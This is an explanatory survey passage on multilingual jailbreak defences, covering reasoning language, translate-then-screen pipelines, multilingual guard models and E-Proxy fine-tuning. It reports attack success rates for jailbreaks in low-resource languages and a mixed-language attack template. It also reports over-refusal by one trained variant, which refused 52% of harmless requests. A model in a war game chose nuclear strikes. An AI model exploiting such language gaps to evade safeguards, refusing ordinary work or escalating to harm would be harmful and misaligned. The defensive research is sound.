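Reasoning models, which became common after 2024, write out their working before they answer. Researchers can read this working, called a reasoning trace, to see which language a model reasons in, and they can change that language. Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025) found in *Language Matters* that several such models reason in English or Chinese by default. Two Alibaba models, QwQ-32B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, reasoned in a different language from their answer in more than 90% of cases. These models already do roughly what Wang and colleagues asked of ChatGPT, so if reasoning in English were enough to close the language gap, they should have little or no gap.

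*Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?* (2025) divides multilingual reasoning into understanding the request, reasoning in the model's dominant language and writing the answer in the user's language. A model can fail at any of these stages. For example, it may mistranslate the request at the start, a weakness that *The Reasoning Lingua Franca* (2025) found in models that reason in English about questions in other languages.

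Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ACTR*, examined the last stage. Their group, based mainly at Nanjing University of Science and Technology and the National University of Singapore, tested Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Google's Gemma4-12B on MultiJail requests in Chinese, Korean, Thai, Afrikaans, Nepali and Bengali. They replaced each reasoning trace with the one the model had written for the English version of the same request, then let the model answer in the original language. The average attack success rate barely changed, falling from 16.09% to 16.03% for Qwen3 and from 8.41% to 7.99% for Gemma4. Qwen3 gave harmful answers to 11.75% of requests in English, but to 27.94% in Nepali even when given the English reasoning.

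Sometimes a model reasoned safely but still gave an unsafe answer. Qwen3 did this for 6.67% of the Nepali requests, compared with less than 0.4% of the English ones. These cases made up only about a quarter of Qwen3's unsafe Nepali answers, but about 60% of Gemma4's unsafe Bengali answers.

To see how far an answer drew on the reasoning, Zhang, Yu and colleagues looked at attention, the mechanism by which a model uses earlier text as it writes each new word. For each word of the answer, they calculated

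*r* = ‖contribution of the reasoning trace‖² / ‖contribution of all earlier text‖²

and averaged *r* over the answer and the upper half of the model's layers to get *R*. The "think gap score" for a language is *R* in English minus *R* in that language, so a positive score means that the answer draws less on the reasoning than it does in English. Languages with higher scores generally had higher attack success rates, though not in every case.

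The decision to refuse may also come too early for the reasoning to affect it much. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) trained a simple classifier on the activations of four open reasoning models at the first word of the trace, and it could predict fairly well whether the model would refuse. In 70% to 97% of cases, depending on the model and the type of prompt, turning reasoning on didn't change whether the model usually refused. They did not compare languages, but if the decision forms while the model reads the prompt, a sentence added to the prompt could influence it without making the model reason in English.

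### Whether English is the safer language to reason in

Telling a model which language to reason in often fails. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025), models told to think in Bengali or Yoruba complied less than 20% of the time. Tam and colleagues used a stronger method, writing the first word or phrase of the reasoning trace themselves, such as "Okay" for English. They then gave four models 2,000 toxic prompts, translated into seven languages, and compared reasoning in English with reasoning in the language of the prompt.

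In six of the languages, the average attack success rate differed by at most one percentage point. The exception was Russian, where the rate was 11.5% when the models reasoned in English and 16.1% when they reasoned in Russian. ChatGPT had also improved most in Russian in 2023, though this may be a coincidence. For QwQ-32B and Qwen3 individually, though, English reasoning raised the rate by 1 to 3.5 points in Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Spanish. The low rates in Telugu (0.8% and 1.6%) may partly reflect the models' poor command of the language.

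Reasoning in English helps ordinary ability much more than it helps safety. On Swahili mathematics problems, the same four models averaged 57.4% when they reasoned in English and 25.9% when they reasoned in Swahili. A developer who makes a model reason in the user's language would therefore lose a good deal of accuracy for a small and uncertain effect on safety. However, as Qi, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *When Models Reason in Your Language*, English reasoning is harder for many users to check.

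The choice of language can matter more when a model has to make a moral judgement. Li, Kang and De Bie (2026), in *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, gave nine reasoning models everyday moral dilemmas in English and Chinese and told them which language to reason in. Changing the reasoning language shifted the share of harsh verdicts by 7.2 percentage points on average, compared with 3.5 points for changing the language of the dilemma. They caution that this instruction controlled only the models' written reasoning, not their internal computation.

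Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, found a much larger effect in a fictional war game. Claude Sonnet 4.6 advised a country that was already winning and could destroy its opponent without risking retaliation. Given an English prompt and told to reason in English, the model chose a nuclear strike in 93% of 30 runs. It did so in 37% when told to reason in Japanese, and in 40% when given the same English prompt with no instruction about reasoning. The instruction to reason in English more than doubled the rate even though the prompt was already in English, so such an instruction can change a model's behaviour for reasons other than a switch of language. This was one model in one scenario, and five of the nine models in the wider study launched in most runs regardless of the prompt's language.

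Models also do not always refuse best in English. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), Ying and colleagues found DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 more vulnerable in English than in Chinese. Qwen3-8B showed the same pattern on MultiJail, with attack success rates of 11.75% in English and 9.21% in Chinese. Instructing Chinese models like these to think in English could steer them towards the less safe of their two main languages.

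### Safety training that includes the reasoning

Some safety training data for reasoning models includes reasoning traces, so a developer who translates the data must decide whether to translate the traces too. Al Sahili, in *Multilingual Safety Alignment Is Not "Just Translate the Prompt"* (2026), compared the options in a five-week project. The project started with STAR-1, a set of about 1,000 English examples that pair requests with careful reasoning about safety. The model, a small version of DeepSeek-R1 with 1.5 billion parameters, had already learned to reason in the user's language. The table shows the percentage of safe answers on two sets of harmful requests, averaged over English, Thai, Spanish, French and Hindi.

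| Training data | StrongREJECT | JBB |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4 | 57.0 |
| English only | 66.0 | 75.4 |
| Translated requests, English reasoning | 80.5 | 83.2 |
| Translated requests and reasoning | 82.6 | 84.2 |

Most of the gain over English-only training came from translating the requests. Translating the reasoning too added 2.1 points on one test and 1.0 on the other, which are small differences given that the tests covered a single model and used an automated judge. The translated data sets were probably also larger than the English one, which could explain part of the gain from translating requests. The version trained on translated reasoning often did better than the English-only version even on English requests. Al Sahili suggests that training on English reasoning teaches safe behaviour in a format that this model does not use when it reasons in Thai. If so, translating the reasoning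 should matter less for the many models that reason in English anyway.

Training on translated reasoning seems to help general ability more than training in English. *Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Across Languages* (2025) found that a modest amount of training on translated reasoning traces improved performance in other languages far more than large-scale training in English.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues trained their models to act on the reasoning they already produced. They translated 700 harmful requests into six languages and had GPT-4o-mini reward the model whenever its answer matched the stance of its reasoning. The reward did not depend on the answer's safety, so a harmful answer that followed harmful reasoning also earned it. They changed only the weights that seemed to matter most when the model used its reasoning. Across seven languages, Qwen3's average attack success rate on MultiJail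 fell from 15.46% to 1.63%. In Swahili, which was not in the training data, it fell from 62.86% to 1.27%.

Applying the same training to randomly chosen weights lowered the share of harmful requests Qwen3 answered almost as far, to an average of 1.90% across the seven languages. But that version refused 52% of the harmless requests in XSTest, a test of over-refusal, compared with 6.4% for the targeted version and 4.4% for the original model.

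## Translating a request into English before screening it

The think-in-English prompt relied on the chatbot to apply its own English safety training. In translate-first screening, the operator instead translates each request into English, and an English classifier checks whether it is harmful before the chatbot answers. In principle, this extends English safety tools to any language with a good translator.

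### The pipeline

Screening a request takes four steps:

1. A detector identifies the language of the request.
2. If the language is not English, a translator turns the request into English.
3. A classifier labels the English text safe or unsafe.
4. The system refuses an unsafe request. It passes a safe one to the chatbot in the original language, and the chatbot answers in that language.

Passing the original request to the chatbot keeps translation errors out of the conversation, but the classifier and the chatbot then receive different texts. If the translator drops the harmful part of a request, the classifier approves the translation and the chatbot still receives the harmful part. The chatbot's answer goes unchecked unless the operator screens it too, and models can answer unsafely in a low-resource language even when the request is in English.

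An outside system can translate the request, or the protected chatbot can do it itself, which is called self-translation. An outside translator may handle a language less well than the chatbot and garble requests that the chatbot can interpret correctly. Self-translation avoids this mismatch, because a chatbot that can't translate a request probably can't answer it usefully either. However, a chatbot with safety training may refuse to translate harmful text, or follow instructions in the text instead of translating them.

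(A defence called backtranslation is something else. As described in *Defending LLMs against Jailbreaking Attacks via Backtranslation* (2024), it works backwards from the model's first response to a prompt that could have produced it, then checks whether the model refuses that prompt.)

Upadhayay and Behzadan (2025) built *X-Guard*, a complete screening pipeline with a separate translator, at the University of New Haven in the United States. They extended mBART-50, a translation model for about 50 languages, to cover 132. They suspected that such models had been trained on little harmful text, so they trained theirs on translations of answers from a chatbot with its safety training removed. Their classifier, a small Qwen model, writes a short assessment before giving its label.

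The classifier labelled 97.2% of test texts correctly in English, but only 70.4% when the texts were in 132 languages and had to be translated first. Upadhayay and Behzadan traced the low scores in several languages to translation failures. The translator averaged 39.7 in its original languages and 19.1 in the new ones on BLEU, which measures word overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100. Google's translation service had produced the foreign-language test texts, so it may have introduced some of the errors before the pipeline received them.

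### How a harmless request can go wrong

Suppose a parent asks in Swahili, "Ninawezaje kuwapiga picha watoto wangu?", which means "How can I photograph my children?" The detector recognises Swahili, the translator produces the English question, and the classifier labels it safe. The chatbot then answers in Swahili with advice about light and camera angles.

In Swahili, *piga* means "hit", but to "hit a picture" is to take a photograph. A weak translator could turn a question about photographing one's children into "How can I hit my children?", which the classifier would block. Translation can also make a harmful request look innocent. In Spain, *chocolate* is slang for hashish, so a literal translation could turn a question about smuggling drugs into one about sweets.

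Errors can start with the language detector, which may confuse closely related languages such as Indonesian and Malay or misjudge a very short message. Code-switching, or mixing languages in one request, makes detection harder. If the parent writes half the question in English, the detector may label all of it English. X-Guard sends text labelled English straight to the classifier, so the Swahili half would not be translated.

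X-Guard has a separate procedure for a known attack that surrounds a harmful question with harmless ones in other languages, in which it translates each question individually. Upadhayay and Behzadan tested this on 100 mixed requests in Nepali, Persian, Maithili, Arabic and Vietnamese, half of them safe. X-Guard classified 83% correctly, compared with 62% for Llama Guard 3, a guard model from Meta that works without translation. All 100 requests followed a single template that X-Guard was designed to recognise, so the result may not extend to requests that switch languages mid-sentence.

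Translation also adds delay. The chatbot can't safely start its answer until the request has been translated and screened, and the translator has to write out the whole request, so long requests take longer. Upadhayay and Behzadan list the computing power X-Guard needs among its limitations, and call the system a proof of concept.

### Evidence from toxicity detection

The best direct test of screening with and without translation used comments that people had labelled toxic or harmless, rather than requests to chatbots. In *Translate, then Detect*, Bell, Sánchez and colleagues (2025) at Meta, University College London and the University of the Basque Country compared classifiers that read the original comments, in 17 languages, with classifiers that read English translations. They measured AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random toxic comment above a random harmless one, so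 0.5 is chance.

In 16 of the languages, Bell and colleagues could test a classifier that had not been trained on data from the same source as the test. This is the usual situation for an operator who downloads a ready-made classifier. The best translation pipeline beat the best direct classifier in 13 of the 16, raising the AUC from 0.64 to 0.85 in Ukrainian and from 0.75 to 0.96 in Turkish. The researchers chose the best combination of translator and classifier separately for each language, which favours translation because it offers more combinations. When they used the same classifier throughout, translation still did better in 12 languages. Against classifiers trained on data from the same source as the test, it did better in only three of seven.

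The 13 languages in which translation won include Kannada, Malayalam, Tamil and Telugu, where its AUCs were between 0.44 and 0.49, worse than chance. Both approaches also scored below 0.5 in Hindi and Hebrew, where translation did not win. The ranking of the two approaches in these six languages therefore means little. The six had the least web text of the languages compared, and five of their test sets came from a single collection of abusive comments in Indian languages, whose labels may not match the definition of toxicity the classifiers were trained on. Translation won convincingly in nine better-resourced languages, namely German, Spanish, French, Italian, Portuguese, Russian, Thai, Turkish and Ukrainian.

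Bell and colleagues also fixed both classifiers and compared the gain in AUC from translation with the amount of web text in each language and with an automatic score of translation quality. The gain grew with both, and depended on them more strongly with NLLB, a dedicated translation model, than with general language models used as translators. Amharic seems to be an exception. It had the least web text of all 17 languages, yet the best translation pipeline reached an AUC of 0.99, compared with 0.88 for a classifier trained on similar Amharic data.

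If the general pattern holds for chatbots, translation will help least where the language gap is often widest. A company that starts translating requests before screening them could see a clear improvement in German and Russian but still leave Bengali or Javanese poorly protected. Bell and colleagues warn that translation may widen the performance gap between well-resourced and poorly resourced languages.

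Toxicity detection is only a rough stand-in for jailbreak detection, because a polite question about making a poison contains no abuse and an insult may not ask for anything dangerous. Abuse may also be harder to translate, since it often relies on slurs and taboos with no English equivalent, whereas a plain request for instructions names an action and an object. But someone attempting a jailbreak might deliberately try to defeat a translation pipeline, which the people who wrote these comments were not doing.

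### Self-translation

Bell and colleagues also ran what is probably the closest test of self-translation. They had Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, label comments as toxic or not, either directly or after making its own English translation. Translating first was slightly better across all 17 languages, and better in six of the seven languages with the least text. A small English classifier did better still on the same translations, beating the Llama judge in six of those seven.

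This suggests that a model may judge a text better after translating it into English, but the evidence is weak. Six of those seven languages are the ones in which the other classifiers scored below chance. Also, the task was to label other people's comments, not to decide whether to answer a request.

In the experiments, Llama did refuse to translate some of the comments, most often in Thai. After further training on ordinary translation examples, it refused less often in every language. Annotators checked some of the comments it had apparently refused before, and it had now translated all of them. Detection improved in 11 of the 17 languages, mostly those with more text. An operator could instead treat a refusal to translate as a sign of harm, but this would also block harmless requests that the translator wrongly refused.

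Chinese groups appear to have published no test of self-translation as a defence for live requests, and little or nothing on using an outside translator to translate requests before screening them. They have used translation mainly to make training data. Deng and colleagues, for example, had ChatGPT translate its own safety examples. *Multilingual Collaborative Defense for Large Language Models* (2025), a Chinese study of safety prompts, noted that little work existed on multilingual protection of any kind. A Sichuan University group's 2026 comparison of 18 earlier jailbreak defences includes four designed for several languages, none of which translates live requests.

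A related method, SelfDefend, has a model check each request in its original language. *LLMs Can Defend Themselves Against Jailbreaking in a Practical Manner* (2024) introduced it and reported that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both recognised a harmful Spanish prompt that had got past GPT-3.5. That was a single prompt in a high-resource language. When the Sichuan group later tested SelfDefend with GPT-3.5 in English and ten low-resource languages, it caught 65% of jailbreak prompts and flagged nearly half of the harmless ones.

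### Screening in the original language with MLJailDe

The alternative is to train a guard model on several languages so that it can screen requests without translating them. Developers usually still have to translate training data, but they do it once, in advance, and can discard bad translations. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) covers 46 languages this way and gives the translator instructions on the script, formality and loanwords of each. *CREST* (2025) translates its data into only 13 high-resource languages, chosen from groups of similar languages, and relies on the similarities within each group to cover 100 languages.

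Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *One Jailbreak, Many Tongues*, the Sichuan study, apply the idea to jailbreak detection. Their detector, MLJailDe, covers English and ten low-resource languages: Bengali, Tamil, Urdu, Malayalam, Marathi, Telugu, Gujarati, Burmese, Javanese and Swahili. They began with 600 English prompts, half benign and half jailbreaks, and set aside 60 for testing. For each of the other 540 prompts and each target language, they built the training data as follows:

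1. A language model writes three different translations and translates each one back into English.
2. A model scores how closely each back-translation matches the original, from 1 to 5, and the researchers discard translations that score below 4.
3. For a benign prompt, they compare the answers that a model gives to the original and to the back-translation, and discard the translation if the answers differ too much. For a jailbreak prompt, they keep the translation only if it still draws a harmful answer.
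4. They keep the translation with the highest score, or none if all three fail.

This produced 2,232 benign and 1,239 jailbreak samples, including the English originals. About 73% of the possible benign translations were kept, but only 36% of the jailbreak translations, because many jailbreaks no longer worked after translation.

The detector uses DeBERTa, a small language model that converts a text into a list of numbers. A further layer shortens this list to 128 numbers, written *z*, and scales it to length 1. Training then combines two objectives. One, *D*, pulls prompts with the same label together and pushes the two classes apart:

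*D* = −Σᵢ (1/|*P*(*i*)|) Σₚ log [ exp(*zᵢ* · *zₚ* / τ) / Σₐ exp(*zᵢ* · *zₐ* / τ) ]

*P*(*i*) is the set of other prompts in the training batch with the same label as prompt *i*, *p* runs over that set, and *a* runs over every prompt in the batch except *i*. The constant τ, set to 0.1, controls how strongly the closest prompts count. *D* falls when a Bengali jailbreak moves closer to a Swahili jailbreak and away from a benign Bengali question, so training encourages the model to ignore the language.

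The other objective, *C*, trains the classifier to output *ŷ*, the probability that a prompt is a jailbreak. With *y* = 1 for jailbreaks and 0 for benign prompts,

*C* = −(1/*N*) Σᵢ [ *w*₁ *yᵢ* log *ŷᵢ* + *w*₀ (1 − *yᵢ*) log(1 − *ŷᵢ*) ]

The weights make up for the smaller number of jailbreaks. Given the class sizes, *w*₁ is about 0.64 and *w*₀ about 0.36. The full objective is 0.55*D* + 0.45*C*.

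Jiang and colleagues translated the 60 test prompts with Google Translate and checked the translations by hand, which gave 330 jailbreaks and 330 benign prompts across the 11 languages. They report precision (the share of flagged prompts that are jailbreaks) and recall (the share of jailbreaks caught), but not false-alarm rates. The counts in the table follow from the precision and recall.

| Detector | Jailbreaks caught, of 330 | Benign prompts flagged, of 330 |
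|---|---|---|
| MLJailDe, reported result | 321 | 1 |
| MLJailDe, a run with the most false alarms | 323 | 10 |
| MLJailDe, unfiltered translations | 325 | 17 |
| MLJailDe, English training data only | 35 | 1 |
| DeBERTa, ordinary fine-tuning on the filtered data | 320 | 11 |
| GPT-5, asked whether the prompt is safe | 329 | 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, asked the same | 330 | 56 |

The reported false-alarm rate of 0.3% and F1 score of 98.5% come from the best of five runs. The average F1 was 97.3%, and the false-alarm rate reached about 3% in two runs. Jiang and colleagues also compared settings and lengths of training on the same test prompts. F1 peaked at 98.5% after 11 passes over the data and was down to 91.1% after 13, so a detector tuned without seeing the test results would probably do somewhat worse.

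Multilingual data accounts for most of the improvement. With English data alone, the detector caught about one jailbreak in ten, and even unfiltered translations raised that to nearly all. Filtering seems to reduce false alarms. The special training objective adds less, since ordinary fine-tuning on the filtered data reached an F1 of 96.8%, close to MLJailDe's average. GPT-5 and Claude caught almost every jailbreak but flagged more benign prompts. They had no training on this data and were asked about safety in general, not jailbreaks.

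Jiang and colleagues tested the detector on unseen languages by leaving each of the ten out of training in turn. F1 averaged 97.1%, and in nine languages the detector flagged none of the 30 benign prompts. Burmese scored lowest, at 87.7%, with five missed jailbreaks and two false alarms. Most of the other languages had related languages in the training data, such as Telugu and Malayalam for Tamil. Javanese and Swahili did not, but they use the same alphabet as English. When the researchers left out six languages at once, F1 stayed at 95.8% or higher.

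These tests use long jailbreak texts, not the short, direct questions in MultiJail. The prompts average 1,526 tokens (words or pieces of words), but the detector reads at most 512. Jiang and colleagues don't report how it handles a one-sentence harmful request in Bengali or compare it with a translate-first pipeline. The detector processes 38 prompts a second on two graphics processors, compared with less than one for the large models they prompted.

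### Qwen3Guard and SEALGuard

Alibaba's Qwen3Guard is a more general guard model that screens requests and answers in 119 languages and dialects. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes three labels: safe, controversial and unsafe. Controversial text counts as unsafe in strict mode and safe in loose mode, so the operator can choose between blocking more harm and blocking fewer harmless requests.

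An operator who picks loose mode to avoid false alarms would lose much more protection outside English. On the RTP-LX prompts, switching the largest model from strict to loose mode lowers its F1 score from 92.1 to 74.8 in English, from 88.4 to 43.5 in Arabic, and from 83.9 to 43.9 on average across 30 less common languages. The modes differ only in how they treat the controversial label, so the model must be giving that label to far more of the harmful text in these languages than in English.

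Even so, training on many languages clearly helps. WildGuard, a guard model trained on English, scores 93.9 on the English prompts and 37.5 on average in the same 30 languages. Qwen3Guard's scores are also more even across languages when it screens answers. In strict mode, it scores 78.4 in English and 77.0 on average in eight less common languages. The Qwen team give no false-alarm rates by language, but they warn that the model may disproportionately flag text from some linguistic groups.

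A second version, Stream Qwen3Guard, labels each token as the chatbot writes it, so the operator can stop a harmful answer partway through. Its scores average about two points lower. In about 86% of 813 test answers, its first alarm came in the sentence that people had marked as the start of the harm. Translating first would make this kind of live screening difficult, because the system would have to keep translating unfinished sentences.

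Outside China, Shan, Fu and colleagues built a guard model at Monash University and the University of Melbourne for English and nine languages used in Southeast Asia, including Thai, Lao, Khmer and Burmese (*SEALGuard*, 2025). They fine-tuned a later version of SeaLLM, the Southeast Asian model family that Deng and colleagues had tested. For data, they used Google Translate to translate 29,604 English prompts into the other languages. They trained on 5% of the data and tested on 90%, keeping all translations of a prompt in the same part.

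SEALGuard caught 97.2% of the harmful prompts, including jailbreaks. Its precision of 98.9% implies a false-alarm rate of about 0.6% on 169,433 safe prompts. Llama Guard 3 caught 59% of plain harmful prompts in English and 50% in the other languages, while OpenAI's moderation tool caught 60% and 29%. SeaLLM, the model SEALGuard was trained from, caught only 15% before the guard training, so ability in these languages was not enough on its own.

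The false-alarm rate is probably lower than it would be in real use. The safe prompts came from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions, while the harmful ones came from safety data sets, so a classifier could separate them partly by style. Few of the safe prompts would have looked dangerous. The training and test prompts also came from the same translation system, so the result may not hold for prompts people write in Lao or Khmer. Prompts with local details could expose further failures, as they did in the chatbots that Neuwinger and colleagues tested.

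## English requests paired with refusals in the target language

Zhang, Guo and colleagues at Peking University developed E-Proxy (short for *English as Defense Proxy*, the title of their 2025 paper), which, unlike a guard model, retrains the chatbot itself. The training data needs almost no translation because it pairs harmful requests in English with refusals in the target language. They chose this pairing after testing whether the language of the request or the language of the answer matters more.

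### Changing the language of the request or the answer

The experiment used two open chatbots, Llama3-8B-Instruct from Meta and DeepSeek-LLM-7B-Chat from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Each model received the MultiJail requests in three forms: in the target language, in English with an instruction to answer in the target language, and in the target language with an instruction to answer in English. The table gives attack success rates in percent, counting only requests for which the model answered in the right language all three times.

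| Model | Request | Answer | High-resource | Medium-resource | Low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3 | target language | target language | 2.08 | 5.17 | 18.79 |
| Llama3 | English | target language | 1.93 | 2.59 | 13.00 |
| Llama3 | target language | English | 1.19 | 0.86 | 2.89 |
| DeepSeek | target language | target language | 10.62 | 31.99 | 28.04 |
| DeepSeek | English | target language | 5.97 | 22.79 | 27.10 |
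| DeepSeek | target language | English | 5.31 | 6.80 | 4.05 |

Llama3 gave harmful answers to 13.00% of requests when it read them in English, where it should recognise harm most easily, but had to answer in a low-resource language (Bengali, Swahili or Javanese). When it read the requests in those languages and answered in English, the rate was only 2.89%. Llama3 therefore seems to have recognised the harm in most of the low-resource requests, but not to have learned to refuse in those languages. DeepSeek's low-resource results show the same pattern more clearly. Giving it the request in English made almost no difference, while having it answer in English cut the rate from 28.04% to 4.05%.

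Poor recognition probably explains some of the failures too. Changing only the request to English lowered Llama3's low-resource rate by almost six points and DeepSeek's medium-resource rate by nine.

The comparison leaves out most of the low-resource requests. Zhang, Guo and colleagues don't say how many remained, but the percentages fit 346 of 945 for Llama3 and 321 for DeepSeek. Llama3's low-resource rate on the full test set was 25.1%, so the omitted requests probably succeeded more often than those that remained. The judging may also have treated English answers differently, because GPT-3.5 translated only the non-English answers before Meta's Llama Guard labelled them all. In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, translating an answer sometimes changed its label. Such errors could explain some of the difference, but hardly a fall from 28% to 4%.

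That 2026 study also tested the effect of the answer language alone, in a different setting. Ten models received harmful requests in English and could fetch a web page in Chinese, Hindi, Igbo or Swahili that helped with the task. They had to answer either in English or in the page's language. In four closed models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, the share of harmful answers rose from 50.3% in English to 57.4% in the page's language. About half of the answers that became harmful had been refusals in English. The rise was 12.3 points in Chinese and Hindi but only 1.4 in Igbo and Swahili, and the smaller rise could be chance. The answer language still matters in these newer models, but its effect was smaller in the low-resource languages, where it had been largest for Llama3.

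The same study casts doubt on how well small models understand low-resource requests. Four open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, including a later version of Llama3-8B, had to summarise the goal of each harmful request. They succeeded with 99.2% of the English requests, but with only 10.0% to 48.4% of those in Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole. A model may still refuse a request it cannot summarise, perhaps because it recognises one alarming word, so Llama3's low rate when answering in English does not prove that it fully understood the requests.

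Evidence from inside models is also divided. Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, examined Sarvam-30B, a model built for English and Indian languages. Midway through the network, the direction that separates harmful from harmless requests was almost the same in English and five Indian languages, with a cosine similarity of about 0.9. Sarvam-30B sends each piece of text to a few of its 128 "experts", smaller networks within the model. In the middle layers, English and the Indian languages shared many of the experts most closely associated with harm. By the last layer, which helps produce the refusal, this overlap had dropped from 0.43 to 0.03, about the level expected by chance. This fits the view that languages share a model's process for recognising harm but not its final step towards refusal.

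*Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. It found that refusal works through much the same internal direction in every language, and that models often separate harmful from harmless requests less clearly outside English. Balani and Panda also found weaker recognition of harmful requests in low-resource languages, and their result held on a second model, Aya Expanse.

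The balance between failing to detect harm and failing to refuse after detecting it probably differs from model to model. Aziz and colleagues tried to restore refusals by strengthening the harm signal whenever a classifier detected harm in a model's activations. Among the harmful requests that Gemma still answered, the classifier had missed the harm in 94%. For Qwen, it had missed the harm in 32%, and Qwen answered the rest despite the stronger signal.

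### The training data

Suppose a developer has English harmful requests *xᵢ* with safe answers *yᵢ*. The usual approach translates both into each target language *l*:

*Translated*(*l*) = { ( trans(*xᵢ*, *l*), trans(*yᵢ*, *l*) ) }

E-Proxy leaves the request in English and puts an instruction in front of it:

*E-Proxy*(*l*) = { ( *p*(*l*) + *xᵢ*, *r*(*l*) ) }

Here *p*(*l*) is the instruction "Please answer in *l*", the plus sign joins two pieces of text, and *r*(*l*) is a fixed refusal in language *l*. The developer merges the sets for all languages and fine-tunes the model on them.

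One Javanese training example begins with "Please answer in Javanese" and continues with an English request for help with identity theft. The answer, which is the same in every Javanese example, is the Javanese for "I cannot provide information or guidance on illegal or harmful activities." A developer therefore has to translate only one sentence per language, and a native speaker could check it in a minute. Because the requests stay in English, they cannot contain translation errors like the one that turned hot-wiring a car into warming it up.

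Zhang, Guo and colleagues took 50 requests from AdvBench, a collection of harmful English requests, and used each in ten languages, for a total of 500 examples. They trained both models with LoRA, the method Li and colleagues had used to train Vicuna.

The English request is meant to draw on the model's existing ability to recognise harm, while the answer supplies the refusal it never learned in Javanese. A real user would write the request in Javanese, without the instruction, so the method works only if the refusals carry over from English requests to Javanese ones. The experiments use the same ten languages for training and testing, so they don't show whether the refusals would also carry over to a language in which the model had seen none.

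Zhang, Guo and colleagues describe E-Proxy as eliciting the model's English safety knowledge. In one respect it uses less of that knowledge than Self-Defense does, because it teaches the model to reproduce a sentence the researchers chose, whereas in Self-Defense the model writes its own explanations of why requests are inappropriate.

### Next-word predictions and changes to the weights

Two analyses address why an English request might work better than a translated one. In the first, Zhang, Guo and colleagues examined the most likely first words of an untrained Llama3's answer. They compared an English request that included an instruction to answer in Chinese with the same request translated into Chinese. The likely first words after the English version included "Sorry" and "Unable", even though the answer was supposed to be in Chinese. There were no English refusal words in the list for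 the translated version.

The effect in this example was weak. The same Chinese token was the most likely first word after both versions. The scores imply that, after the English version, this token was about 300 times as likely as "Sorry".

They then ran the comparison on MultiJail in nine languages, counting how often the 40 most likely first tokens included an English refusal word such as "cannot", "sorry" or "impossible". In low-resource languages such as Swahili and Javanese, this happened about four times as often with the English requests as with the translated ones. But any English text makes English words more likely to come next. Without harmless English requests for comparison, the count can't show whether the model was responding to the harm or to the English. The count also leaves out refusal words in the target language.

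The other analysis estimated how much each kind of training example would disturb the model. Zhang, Guo and colleagues took ten AdvBench requests in ten languages and calculated the effect of a single training step on each. For a weight matrix *w* and a training example with gradient *G*, the updated matrix is

*ŵ* = *w* − η *N*(*w*) *G* / ‖*G*‖

where η = 0.01 sets the size of the step and *N*(*w*) is the number of trainable weights in the matrix. They then measured how far the space spanned by the matrix's columns had turned. If *U* and *V* are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the old and new column spaces, the singular values of *U*ᵀ*V* are the cosines of the principal angles θ₁, …, θᵣ between the two spaces. The distance is

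PAD(*w*, *ŵ*) = √( sin²θ₁ + … + sin²θᵣ )

The distance is zero if the column space hasn't turned. English requests produced smaller distances than translated ones in every layer and at every resource level, and low-resource translations produced the largest. Zhang, Guo and colleagues conclude that English requests preserve more of the model's general ability.

This evidence is indirect. The formula rescales every gradient to the same length, so it ignores differences in how strongly examples change the weights. The columns of a full-rank square matrix span the whole space before and after a step, so the distance can detect changes in only some of a model's matrices. A single step may also be a poor guide to the effect of hundreds of steps in which the model repeatedly sees the same refusals.

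### The comparison with other defences

Zhang, Guo and colleagues compared E-Proxy with Self-Defense, an English prompt and two kinds of training on translated data. They measured attack success on MultiJail and general ability on multiple-choice exam questions, with 100 questions in English and 1,710 in Arabic, Bengali, Korean, Swahili and Chinese. The table gives the results as percentages.

| Model | Defence | Attack success, average | High-resource | Medium-resource | Low-resource | English exam | Multilingual exam |
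|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3 | None | 10.9 | 2.86 | 7.41 | 25.1 | 61.0 | 47.0 |
| Llama3 | English prompt | 3.08 | 1.83 | 2.43 | 5.40 | – | – |
| Llama3 | Translated safety data | 1.05 | 0.24 | 1.16 | 2.01 | 56.0 | 25.2 |
| Llama3 | Translated and general data | 2.73 | 0.87 | 1.06 | 6.88 | 53.0 | 10.1 |
| Llama3 | Self-Defense | 7.87 | 2.70 | 6.24 | 16.4 | 54.0 | 32.5 |
| Llama3 | E-Proxy | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.42 | 0.11 | 61.0 | 44.2 |
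| DeepSeek | None | 22.4 | 9.84 | 31.6 | 29.7 | 47.0 | 31.6 |
| DeepSeek | English prompt | 9.27 | 5.48 | 11.22 | 12.38 | – | – |
| DeepSeek | Translated safety data | 2.16 | 0.63 | 2.33 | 4.02 | 48.0 | 30.0 |
| DeepSeek | Translated and general data | 3.40 | 1.83 | 4.55 | 4.34 | 48.0 | 29.5 |
| DeepSeek | Self-Defense | 11.3 | 1.67 | 18.4 | 17.0 | 48.0 | 31.6 |
| DeepSeek | E-Proxy | 0.92 | 0.48 | 1.48 | 0.95 | 48.0 | 30.6 |

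On Llama3, E-Proxy reduced the number of harmful answers from about 343 to 7 out of 3,150, and training on translated safety data reduced it to 33. Both methods nearly eliminated harmful answers on this test, and the difference between them is small compared with the errors that judge models make. They differed much more in their effect on Llama3's general ability. The model trained on translated data scored 25.2% on the multilingual exam, where random guessing would score 25% because each question has four options. The E-Proxy model scored 44.2%, less than three points below the original model.

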